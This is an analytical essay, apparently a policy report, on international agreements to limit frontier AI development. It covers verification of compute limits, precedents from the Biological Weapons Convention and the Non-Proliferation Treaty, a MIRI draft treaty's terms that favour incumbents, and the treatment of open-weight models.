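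- Preventing escape from the control regime. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic have to show that nobody is using a monitored facility for a forbidden purpose. As a last resort, the authorities can cut its power.
- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition of resources. Every new chip has to end up in a monitored facility. This is practical because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, three firms supply the specialised memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits.
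- Detecting hidden capacity. Someone has to find the chips that already exist outside the monitored facilities.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the measures for known facilities and new chips to keep working if the parties lower the computing limit, though at a higher cost. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. That search has received less attention, since most of the measures in the eight proposals concern facilities that inspectors already know about.

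The available figures suggest that many chips could remain hidden. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is only 5 per cent of the total, but it would fill a hundred facilities with 10,000 chips each. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch has located only 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for large facilities.

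Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because facilities of that size have distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller ones increasingly look like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them to check. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

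The MIRI draft allows at most 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which is 1/625 of the level at which satellites become reliable. The following times show how much this gap matters. They are how long a cluster would take to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP at the speed the draft assumes.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Reliable if nobody is hiding the facility |
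| 1,000 | 12 days | Much harder |
| 100 | 4 months | No distinctive features to look for |
| 16 | 2 years | Below the limit, so no violation in itself |

These times assume that larger clusters run as efficiently as small ones, so they understate how long a violator would need. Even so, a cluster much too small for satellites to find reliably could exceed the training limit in less than a month.

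The comparison is a little unfair to the draft, because its 16-chip limit does not depend on satellites. Scher and colleagues would combine compulsory declarations with sales records, electricity data, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The search for old chips is also mostly a one-off. If the parties track every new chip, a hidden stock cannot grow. But any chips missed at the start would become more useful as algorithms improved.

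Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, whose software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Four cases are very few, and intelligence agencies may be able to do much better. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide data centres. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range they stress is very uncertain.

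They also left out several matters that negotiators could not avoid. They considered only technical feasibility, although legal or commercial objections might block an inspection that is technically feasible. They did not examine consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors, and they did not ask how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement or what should happen after someone discovers a violation.

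### Which checks would be ready at signature

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin visiting data centres immediately to count the chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Most of the other checks in their report would need years of research first.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion and describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. These have precedents, and governments could set them up with relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how effective they would be against a state whose staff are loyal or frightened.

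The other three layers rely on equipment. Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do. Separate devices could intercept data passing between chips, or measure signs of activity such as power use, and inspectors could compare the results with the operator's declarations. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get around all three layers until researchers make substantial progress. Engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

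Some technical measures might be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also favour limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data with anything outside the group. Developers could still use the chips to answer users' questions, but could not use them efficiently in a large training run. This limit would need only small changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the building but would not have to see any code.

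The checks available soonest are among the most intrusive. A foreign inspector who walks through a data centre may see things that its owner wants to keep secret, whereas a well-designed device could confirm a single fact and reveal nothing else. A hurried agreement would have to rely on inspectors at first, because the devices would not be ready for several years. In the test ban talks, the Soviet Union would accept no more than three site visits a year, and in 2001 the United States objected to visits to its laboratories. Negotiators who met the same resistance would be likely to write only that the parties "shall develop appropriate verification measures".

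If they had to do that, they could limit the damage with an agreement that admitted inspectors at once for a fixed period and let the parties replace them with devices as each device passed a joint test. The companies most annoyed by the inspectors would then have a reason to help develop the devices. This assumes enough inspectors exist. A data centre inspector has to understand the hardware and be acceptable to both governments, and no international agency employs people to do this job.

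### Chips as a stand-in for capability

The parties would have to choose between limiting capability, which is what they care about, and limiting something they can check. No inspector can establish that a model lacks a capability. Chips are far easier to check, but the amount of computation a developer uses is only a rough guide to what the resulting model can do. Baker and colleagues point out more generally that even if inspectors could prove that a developer stayed below some number of operations, or that a model scored below some level in a test, someone would still have to show that the rule prevented the harm it was meant to prevent.

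The problem gets worse over time, because better algorithms would force the parties to keep lowering the limit. If they cut it from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, 100 chips could exceed it in twelve days, a violation that would previously have taken 1,000 chips. Inspectors would have to find a facility a tenth of the size among many more candidates.

In Mahley's terms, AI chips currently resemble chemical weapons more than biological ones. Few factories can make them, and the largest data centres are easy to spot. Lowering the limit makes the inspectors' task more like searching for one suspicious laboratory among tens of thousands. If the parties keep the limit unchanged, inspectors can continue to enforce it, but it permits more capable models each year. Negotiators in a hurry would probably choose a high limit and keep it there, since they could honestly tell their parliaments that it was verifiable.

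An agreement could still use capability tests to trigger further checks, rather than to certify compliance. Success in a test is good evidence that a model has a capability, but a model that fails may have it too. A party whose model succeeded at a listed task would have to notify the others and admit inspectors to the facility where it was trained. Because a developer could avoid running the test, the agreement would also have to require testing for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. This threshold would only determine which models to test, so setting it at the wrong level would do less harm than it would in an outright ban.

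### Whether partial checks can deter

A common reply to all these difficulties is that verification does not have to be perfect, because even a moderate chance of being caught may deter a government from cheating. James Leonard, a former American ambassador, used similar reasoning at a congressional hearing two weeks before the United States rejected the biological protocol. According to the summary published with Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, he accepted that the text had clear imperfections but argued that completing it would still improve American security.

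Combining several weak checks can help a lot. If six independent checks each had a one-in-five chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 74 per cent. The real figure would be lower because the checks would not be fully independent. For example, a state that can intimidate whistleblowers can also tell its scientists what to say in interviews. The six layers that Baker and colleagues describe are also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A smaller project would involve fewer people and leave fewer traces, so each check would be less likely to catch it.

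The chance of detection needed to deter a violation depends on what the violator stands to gain. A government that expects a small commercial advantage might not risk even a 20 per cent chance of exposure, while one that believes the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others might accept an 80 per cent chance, especially if it hoped to finish before anyone could react. Partial verification is therefore most likely to work for modest rules, such as a duty to report large training runs, and least likely to work for a total ban on the technology that governments want most.

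Deterrence also requires consequences for violations. The American accusation in 1984 did not stop the Soviet programme, which continued for about another eight years. The Soviet Union could deny the charge, and the convention gave the United States no way to make it prove its innocence. But people who had worked in the programme did much to expose it eventually, which is some support for protecting whistleblowers in an AI agreement from the start.

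Drafters could improve on the 1972 text without any new technology. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation, and that in nuclear non-proliferation such a refusal can count as a sign that a state is hiding something worse. An inspector turned away from a data centre would then have established a breach without learning what was inside. Inspectors must be able to request access without approval from a body where the suspected state has a veto. In 1984 the United States had no right to demand an inspection, so the Soviet Union could not commit a violation by refusing one.

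## Terms that favour the states and companies already ahead

The Biological Weapons Convention imposed the same duties on all its parties, although the Soviet Union's veto in the Security Council gave it an advantage over most of the others. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divides its parties into two classes with different duties, and the leading AI powers could easily write an agreement with a similar division.

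### The two classes of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA). Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. A country that tested later could join only by giving up its weapons.

The non-nuclear states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept IAEA inspections of all their civilian nuclear material. The nuclear states promise not to hand over weapons or help others make them, but the treaty does not require them to admit inspectors. In return, Article IV gives every party a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race "at an early date" and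 towards disarmament, but it sets no deadline and no number of warheads.

India helped to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then refused to sign it. *NPT and Security Assurances* (Husain, 1968), a top-secret note by an Indian ambassador, lists his government's public objections: the treaty did nothing to stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons, had no real link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and imposed inspections only on countries without the bomb. In *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Haksar (1968) advised the prime minister that the treaty would add another division to the world. He also pointed out that two of the five nuclear powers would not sign, including China, India's hostile neighbour. When the General Assembly voted on the treaty, four states opposed it and 21 abstained, including India,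 France and Brazil, according to the roll call the IAEA printed with the text.

The two notes also show that India's objections were partly tactical. Husain conceded that the complaint about existing arsenals was "purely tactical", because the treaty concerned the spread of weapons and even its most ardent opponents had not proposed an amendment on that point. Haksar thought it "safe to predict" that any improvements would not go far enough. He told the delegation to vote for those that gathered support and then explain that they fell short. Fairer terms might therefore not have brought India in, but the unequal terms gave it an argument it could use for decades. In 2014 India still ruled out joining as a non-nuclear state, pending "non-discriminatory" disarmament, according to Madhyamam's *India votes against United Nations draft resolutions on NPT*.

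Other governments tried to improve the bargain. Burma wanted failure to disarm to be grounds for leaving the treaty, and Romania wanted the parties to consider what to do if there were no specific disarmament measures within five years. The final text included neither proposal. Husain expected Washington and Moscow, which wanted to finish quickly, to accept only minor or very popular changes. Their hurry gave them a reason to refuse, but they would probably have refused anyway because both proposals would have called their own arsenals into question.

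The nuclear powers were exempt from inspections. Switzerland, West Germany, Spain, Romania and Burma suggested inspecting those powers' civilian plants, partly so that their own industries would not be at a commercial disadvantage. The United States and Britain offered to admit inspectors, subject to national security. Husain thought the offer largely illusory, because a country with a weapons programme could hide anything inside that programme.

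### What the division achieved and what it cost

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, generally gets credit for keeping the number down. It is hard to say how much it deserves, because the weapons are expensive and many countries that could have built them had American protection. But inspections made it much riskier for a government to start a secret programme, and governments accepted those inspections under a treaty that let five countries keep the bomb.

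The most obvious drawback of the terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is that India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, then left and built them too. The treaty also offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. India got some of that technology while keeping its weapons, through a civil nuclear agreement with the United States that needed congressional approval in 2008 (discussed in the Stimson Center's *India and NPT After 50 Years*). Countries that had given up nuclear weapons under the treaty could reasonably have felt cheated.

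The nuclear powers have been slow to keep their promise to pursue disarmament. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). This is far below the 1980s peak of roughly 70,000, but the reductions came mainly from agreements between Washington and Moscow, the last of which, New START, expired in February 2026.

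The treaty's review conference failed in May 2026, for the third time in a row. These failures are weak evidence that the two-class bargain is wearing out. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) reports differing views on disarmament, which would fit that explanation. But Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and says that single regional issues also caused the failures in 2015 and 2022.

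### Four routes to the same result

An AI agreement does not need to name two classes of state in order to create them. It could favour those already ahead in four ways:

1. It caps new training but leaves existing, stronger models in use.
2. It reserves decisions for the founders.
3. It imposes compliance costs that only large firms can bear.
4. Its drafters rely on information that only the leading firms hold.

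The MIRI draft is a good test of the first two. It would stop the United States and China along with everyone else, so any advantage it gives them is probably a side effect.

### Existing models under the MIRI draft

The draft bans new training above 10^24 FLOP but lets people keep using older models trained with far more. Scher and colleagues explain that many of these models have open weights, so it would not be feasible to stop people from running them. Developers could switch off models that exist only on their own servers, but the draft allows these too because Scher and colleagues want the public to keep the benefits of current AI.

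Suppose a company has a model trained with 10^26 FLOP when the agreement takes effect, and the agreement limits newcomers to a hundredth of that compute. If algorithmic progress continued at 3x a year, a newcomer could match the older model within the limit after about 4.2 years. But the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. If that slowed progress to 1.5x a year, catching up would take 11.4 years, so more effective restrictions would prolong the company's lead. A newcomer could catch up faster through distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, but leading companies' terms of service generally forbid customers to use outputs to build a competitor.

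The draft's limit on further training works against the company. Anyone who continues to train an existing model may add at most 10^23 FLOP, which in this example is 0.1 per cent of the original computation and a tenth of what a newcomer may use to train a new model. The company keeps its head start but cannot do much to extend it, which suggests that the draft was not intended to protect the leading firms.

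The rules on access are less generous than the NPT's. Scher and colleagues suggest offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure to encourage them to join, but the articles on training, chips and testing give no party a right to use another's models. When the coalition's technical body tests a model, other parties get access to that model only if its owner agrees.

The chip rules would also preserve existing advantages. Parties may normally sell AI chips to one another, but a sale of chipmaking equipment needs the approval of both the United States and China. Equipment is treated more strictly because chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a factory keeps producing them, and a country might build one and then leave the agreement. That danger is real, but a country without an advanced chip factory today might depend on its rivals' factories for as long as the agreement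 lasted, which could be decades.

### A council of two

The draft's Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. It has power over almost everything important.

| Matter | United States and China | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Technical limits | Each can veto a change | May join the debate if the council invites them |
| Amendments | Adopt them by agreement between themselves | May recommend them, but the council need not act |
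| Short-notice inspections of suspected sites | Each can veto any inspection, including one at home | May request one |
| Training runs above 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors from each must approve every run in writing | Need both approvals for runs on their territory |
| Information from monitoring | Receive all of it | Receive what the technical body decides to share |

An Indian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would therefore have to show its code and data to American and Chinese inspectors, and either could refuse to allow the training. India could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site in Nevada, but the United States could block it. Taiwan would have even less say, despite its importance in chipmaking. Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections and declare itself bound by the agreement without joining, as it does with the NPT.

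Scher and colleagues favour a small council mainly because the agreement can respond faster to new technology when fewer parties have to approve a change. For example, if each member independently had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, two members would both accept it 81 per cent of the time, but ten would all accept it only 35 per cent. They also argue that the structure reflects where power already lies. They take no position on who should eventually sit on the council, and expect that states with particular leverage over AI may join it.

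Speed is a good reason to have few vetoes over technical limits, although much of the draft's speed comes from another provision, which lets the head of the technical body change some limits immediately for thirty days. But speed does not justify denying other parties a vote on amendments to the agreement's basic structure, which are rarely urgent, or letting a suspected state block an inspection of itself. The United States and China would still watch each other through their intelligence agencies and inspectors at declared facilities, so the veto might do little harm between them. Everyone else would have to trust that the two had not agreed to overlook each other's violations.

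The MIRI draft shares decision rights less equally than the NPT does. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's board, which governs nuclear inspections, as a precedent for the council, but that board has 35 members, and amending the NPT takes a majority of all parties as well as the consent of the nuclear powers. The draft's duties are much more equal than the NPT's, since the United States and China face the same training limits as everyone else and must admit inspectors to their data centres. The two founders would also pay for the coalition's regular budget.

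### Costs that only large firms can bear

A fixed cost hurts a small firm more than a large one. If an annual audit cost $2 million, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4 per cent of it on the audit, and one with $10 million would spend 20 per cent.

American states have tried to avoid favouring the companies already ahead. Illinois's 2026 frontier AI law, SB 315, is the first in the United States to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but only those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year need the annual audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York use the same revenue threshold, which includes the revenue of affiliated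 companies, so a large technology company cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

The penalties are small for firms of this size. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, at most 0.6 per cent of the revenue threshold for the audit rule. Such a law seems unlikely to drive a leading firm out of business or keep a small one from starting.

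The revenue threshold will matter more as computing gets cheaper. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of the developers of those models may be fairly small.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger. By 2025 Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had raised billions of dollars without selling a product. A developer like that could train a very powerful model without exceeding a $500 million revenue threshold, and a government laboratory has no revenue at all. An international agreement that copied this threshold would exempt some of the projects that worry governments most.

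Even a voluntary scheme can favour incumbents if it offers a valuable reward. As introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify voluntarily participating developers as having taken enough care. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. A firm that could not afford certification would have had to compete with larger rivals that had more legal protection.

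The MIRI draft has no revenue threshold, and its monitoring begins at a very low level of computing. Renting chips for a run of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $7,000, at $2.50 an hour per H100. The developer would have to wait for inspectors from two governments to visit the site and approve the run, and their travel alone could cost more than the computing. A large company with many runs at one site could accommodate resident inspectors, but a university department with one run a year might give up. The draft lets the technical body presume approval for safe uses such as medicine, which would help if the body acted quickly. For other runs, the agreement's founders could pay all inspection costs and promise an answer within, say, ten days.

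### Rules drafted with the leading firms' information

If the leading AI companies gave a government misleading technical advice, very few people outside those companies could correct it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers. They also quote David Luan, who led an AI research laboratory at Amazon, as saying he would trust "sub-150" people with the computing budget for a leading model. A treaty's technical body would need some of these people to decide which training methods to permit, and many would arrive with shares in their former employers or hope to go back.

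A company could use this position to its advantage without lying. When asked for advice, it could suggest a compute threshold just above what its own next model needs and recommend as safe the methods it has already mastered.

The public record of 2025 does not show the leading firms uniting to shape regulation in their favour. In July Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted. In August the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. In September Anthropic endorsed the bill that became California's frontier AI law. If strict rules mainly shut out competitors, the leading firms would have less reason to fight them.

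Anthropic's endorsement still shows how the problem can arise. The company argued that the California bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. This suggests the requirements are workable, but it also means the companies consulted would have to change very little, while a new entrant would have to build the same systems from scratch. The Illinois law similarly has each developer write and publish its own safety framework, which raises the same doubt about audits as the White House accord.

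### The case for unequal terms

Most of this criticism assumes that a cap benefits those already ahead, but a defender of the MIRI draft could reply that they would lose the most from it. The leading companies have spent enormous sums expecting to sell better models, which the draft would forbid them to build. Scher and colleagues accept that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets. A newcomer would lose only the chance of catching up. The leading companies would also have to compete with one another using models they could barely improve, and with open-weight models that anyone could run for the cost of the computing, so few of them would choose the cap over an open race.

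An agreement may also be impossible without unequal terms. In 1968 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have signed a treaty that required it to disarm. An AI agreement needs the United States and China even more, because most of the development it would limit takes place there. If each insists on a veto, a council of two may be the only practical kind. Other countries would have little say in such an agreement, but they could still prefer it to a race over which they have no say.

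Finally, the whole purpose of an agreement may be to limit the number of leading developers. Few people fault the NPT for denying countries an equal chance to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors can watch five companies more closely than five hundred, and with fewer competitors, each company has less reason to cut corners on safety. On this view, helping newcomers catch up would be a mistake, even if it seemed fair.

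These arguments justify a good deal of inequality, but they have limits. An agreement can leave a leading company much worse off than an open race would and still widen its lead over every smaller rival, and newcomers will care more about that lead. The argument about limiting numbers also supports restrictions only on dangerous models, and is no reason to keep other countries from using existing models or voting on the rules.

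Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without global enforcement, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years. Washington and Beijing could therefore start a pause without the rest of the world, but could not sustain it alone for long. The Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, could demand a great deal for its cooperation. In a hurried negotiation it might not get the chance, because two delegations can finish a text in weeks and present it to everyone else as complete.

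### Telling a safety term from a protective one

A term can both protect people and favour incumbents, so the proposer's motives are a poor guide to whether it is justified. It is more useful to check whether another version would reduce the danger as much while giving the incumbent less. If such a version exists, the founders should have to explain why they prefer the original. Otherwise, the incumbent's advantage is an unavoidable result of reducing the danger that much.

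| Term | Safety reason | Version with less advantage for incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10^23 FLOP of further training for existing models | Stops owners from making strong models stronger | None needed, since it mainly restrains incumbents |
| Existing closed models stay in use | None, but the public keeps useful services | Owners must sell access to all parties on equal terms |
| Both founders must approve sales of chipmaking equipment | Makes it harder to build up capacity and then leave | Published criteria, with reasons for each refusal |
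| Either founder can veto an inspection of itself | None | The suspected state has no vote |
| Only the founders vote on amendments | Weak, since few amendments are urgent | Other parties vote on changes to structure, but not on urgent limits |
| Audits only above $500 million in revenue | None, but spares small firms the cost | Audits according to the computation used, with public money for small firms |

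The test will not settle every case. For example, selling access to existing models on equal terms would spread the benefits more widely but also let more people misuse the models. The last row shows that a rule can also err in the other direction, by sparing small firms even though this reduces safety somewhat.

Negotiators with only a few weeks could not work through every term in this way, but they could make the founders' privileges temporary. The MIRI draft provides for a review conference after three years, to which the council must invite all parties, but the conference has no power to change anything. If the council's exclusive right to amend the agreement lapsed at that conference unless a majority of the parties renewed it, the founders would have a reason to use their position fairly until then. The NPT's parties had a similar opportunity in 1995, when the treaty had run for 25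 years and a majority had to decide whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states thereby gave up their best chance to demand progress on disarmament at regular intervals.

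## Whether the agreement covers models with published weights

Anyone can already use some strong models without asking their developers. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2.5. Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, then built its own proprietary coding model on it, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026).

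If governments later decided that Kimi K2.5 was dangerous, Moonshot could delete the weights from its own servers. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that withdrawing published weights has no practical effect, because copies remain online. Moonshot would not know who was running the model and could not control what Anysphere or anyone else trained it to do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer that releases weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

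Negotiators have usually written rules on transfers with physical goods in mind. A missile has one owner at a time, and customs officers can stop it at a border. When a developer publishes a model's weights, it keeps the original and does not choose who receives copies, and every recipient can pass copies on to others.

### How European and American rules treated publication

The EU's AI Act puts duties on whoever places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the developer gives the model away. Normally the developer must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information about the model to companies that build on it. Article 53 lifts both duties if the developer uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training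 data.

The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, which regulators presume above 10^25 FLOP. Most leading open models fall below that threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and that OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, with 4.9 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, against 150 for OpenAI's closed model GPT-5, which used perhaps eleven times as much computation. (Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's computation speculative.) The Act would therefore presume that GPT-5 poses systemic risk but would not presume the same of Kimi K2.5, which is almost as capable, although the European Commission could still designate Kimi K2.5.

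Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, anyone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the new version, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Kimi K2.5, that would be about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take sixteen H100 chips almost four years. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently reach this level. A company that retrains an open model to write malicious software would normally use far less computation, so it would not become the provider under this rule.

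The US Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with exceptions for some allied countries. It exempted published weights because officials judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, since controlling them would have achieved little. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send a model to one customer in Brazil but not to publish it for the whole world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying, so the exemption for published weights was never tested in practice.

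### A sample clause with three possible meanings

A hurried agreement might contain the sentence "parties shall not transfer covered models to non-parties". Defining a covered model would be hard, but assume the drafters have done it. Suppose a French developer publishes the weights of one in March, and the agreement takes effect in June with France as a party. In July, a software company in a country that is not a party downloads the weights and trains the model to find security flaws. It publishes the new version in August.

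| | Publication is a prohibited transfer | Publication is exempt | The text does not mention publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the clause binds | Anyone in a party who puts covered weights online, possibly including hosting sites | Only holders of unpublished weights | Whoever each party thinks it binds |
| Weights already published | The March release stays lawful, but hosts may have to remove the file | Anyone may go on copying them | One party may order removal while another allows hosting |
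| Who is responsible for the August version | Nobody, because the modifier is in a non-party. A modifier in a party would be responsible for publishing it | Nobody, wherever the modifier is | Unclear if the modifier is in a party, otherwise nobody |

If publication counts as a transfer, a clause barring transfers to non-parties becomes a ban on publishing covered models, since a developer cannot publish only to parties. The ban does not cover the French company, because treaties do not normally apply to acts that took place before they entered into force. A website that is based in a party and still offers the file in July is in a weaker position, because each download could count as a new transfer.

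The ban would stop most strong releases if China joined but very few if it did not. According to Transpacifica, Chinese laboratories provide practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models.

The United States might have trouble enforcing a ban on publishing model weights at home. Scher and colleagues mention a 1979 case in which the government tried to stop a magazine from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether that kind of restriction violates freedom of speech. Judges might not treat model weights like a magazine article, but courts could take years to settle the question.

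An exemption for publication would avoid these problems but create a worse one, because a party that wanted to help a friendly non-party could have its developers publish a model instead of sending it. It would also penalise caution, since a company that shared its weights with one trusted laboratory abroad would break the rule, while a company that published them would not.

If the text does not mention publication, France could argue that its developer chose no recipient and so transferred nothing. Another party could reply that offering a model to everyone includes offering it to non-parties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers to transfer their weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", and similar wording here would strengthen that reply. But once a developer had published weights under France's interpretation, a ruling against that interpretation a year later would not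 undo the release. Leaving publication out of the text would therefore usually have the same effect as exempting it.

### Published models in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft avoids part of this problem by regulating training instead of transfers. People may keep using weights that are already public, but Scher and colleagues limit further training enough to rule out large modifications. For Kimi K2.5, the limit would be about 2 per cent of the computation Moonshot used to train it. The limit applies to anyone who trains the model in a country that is party to the agreement, so it assigns responsibility for modification much more clearly than the sample clause does.

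The limit would be hard to enforce because the sixteen chips that anyone may keep outside a monitored facility could use up the whole allowance in 73 days. Removing a model's safeguards takes much less computation. For instance, training a model with 32 billion parameters on ten million tokens of harmful examples would need about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the amount that a developer must report. AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The draft could therefore keep people from making old models much more capable, but not from removing the safeguards that stop those models from helping criminals.

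The draft is less clear about publishing new models. Its articles on training and testing let the technical body pause a worrying training run and examine the finished model, but they set no conditions for releasing the weights. Inspectors could perhaps approve a run above 10^22 FLOP only on condition that the weights stay secret. Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties could deny non-parties access to models on developers' servers, but this would achieve little if the same models were available to download. They also recommend, in a separate list of preparatory steps, that the United States and China work out standards for open weights to address biological and similar weapons, so they seem to regard the matter as unfinished.

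### How far open models lag behind closed ones

If an agreement kept closed models from non-parties but exempted those with published weights, non-parties would get each new level of capability only after open models had caught up. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes this as a slight widening since October 2025, when Epoch estimated a lag of about three months.

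AISI tested only hacking skills and found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months. It gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models of February 2026. AISI also ran longer tests on simulated company networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these tests as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and the simulated networks had no defenders. For most of 2025, AISI had estimated the lag at 6 to 10 months.

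Other evaluators suggest open models may be further behind. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch's four-month gap nearly eight months. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, thought GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking skills of any open model at its release but was still well behind the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer finding, from October, that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind in hacking. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, adds that both Epoch and CAISI test models with simple standard tools rather than the programming tools that developers train them to use.

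Even the longest of these estimates is under a year. A rule that exempted publication would therefore delay non-parties by only months, which would help defenders prepare but would not keep a capability away from anyone for long. The lag could be quite different under an actual agreement. Open developers could catch up completely if the agreement stopped companies from building stronger closed models, though they might fall further behind if closed developers also managed to prevent distillation.

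### Why both governments might prefer vague wording

The United States has not decided whether it is for or against open weights. In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a plan for voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. The plan exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the government would test only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, although officials might review an open model later if its capabilities jumped. Two weeks later, the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026).

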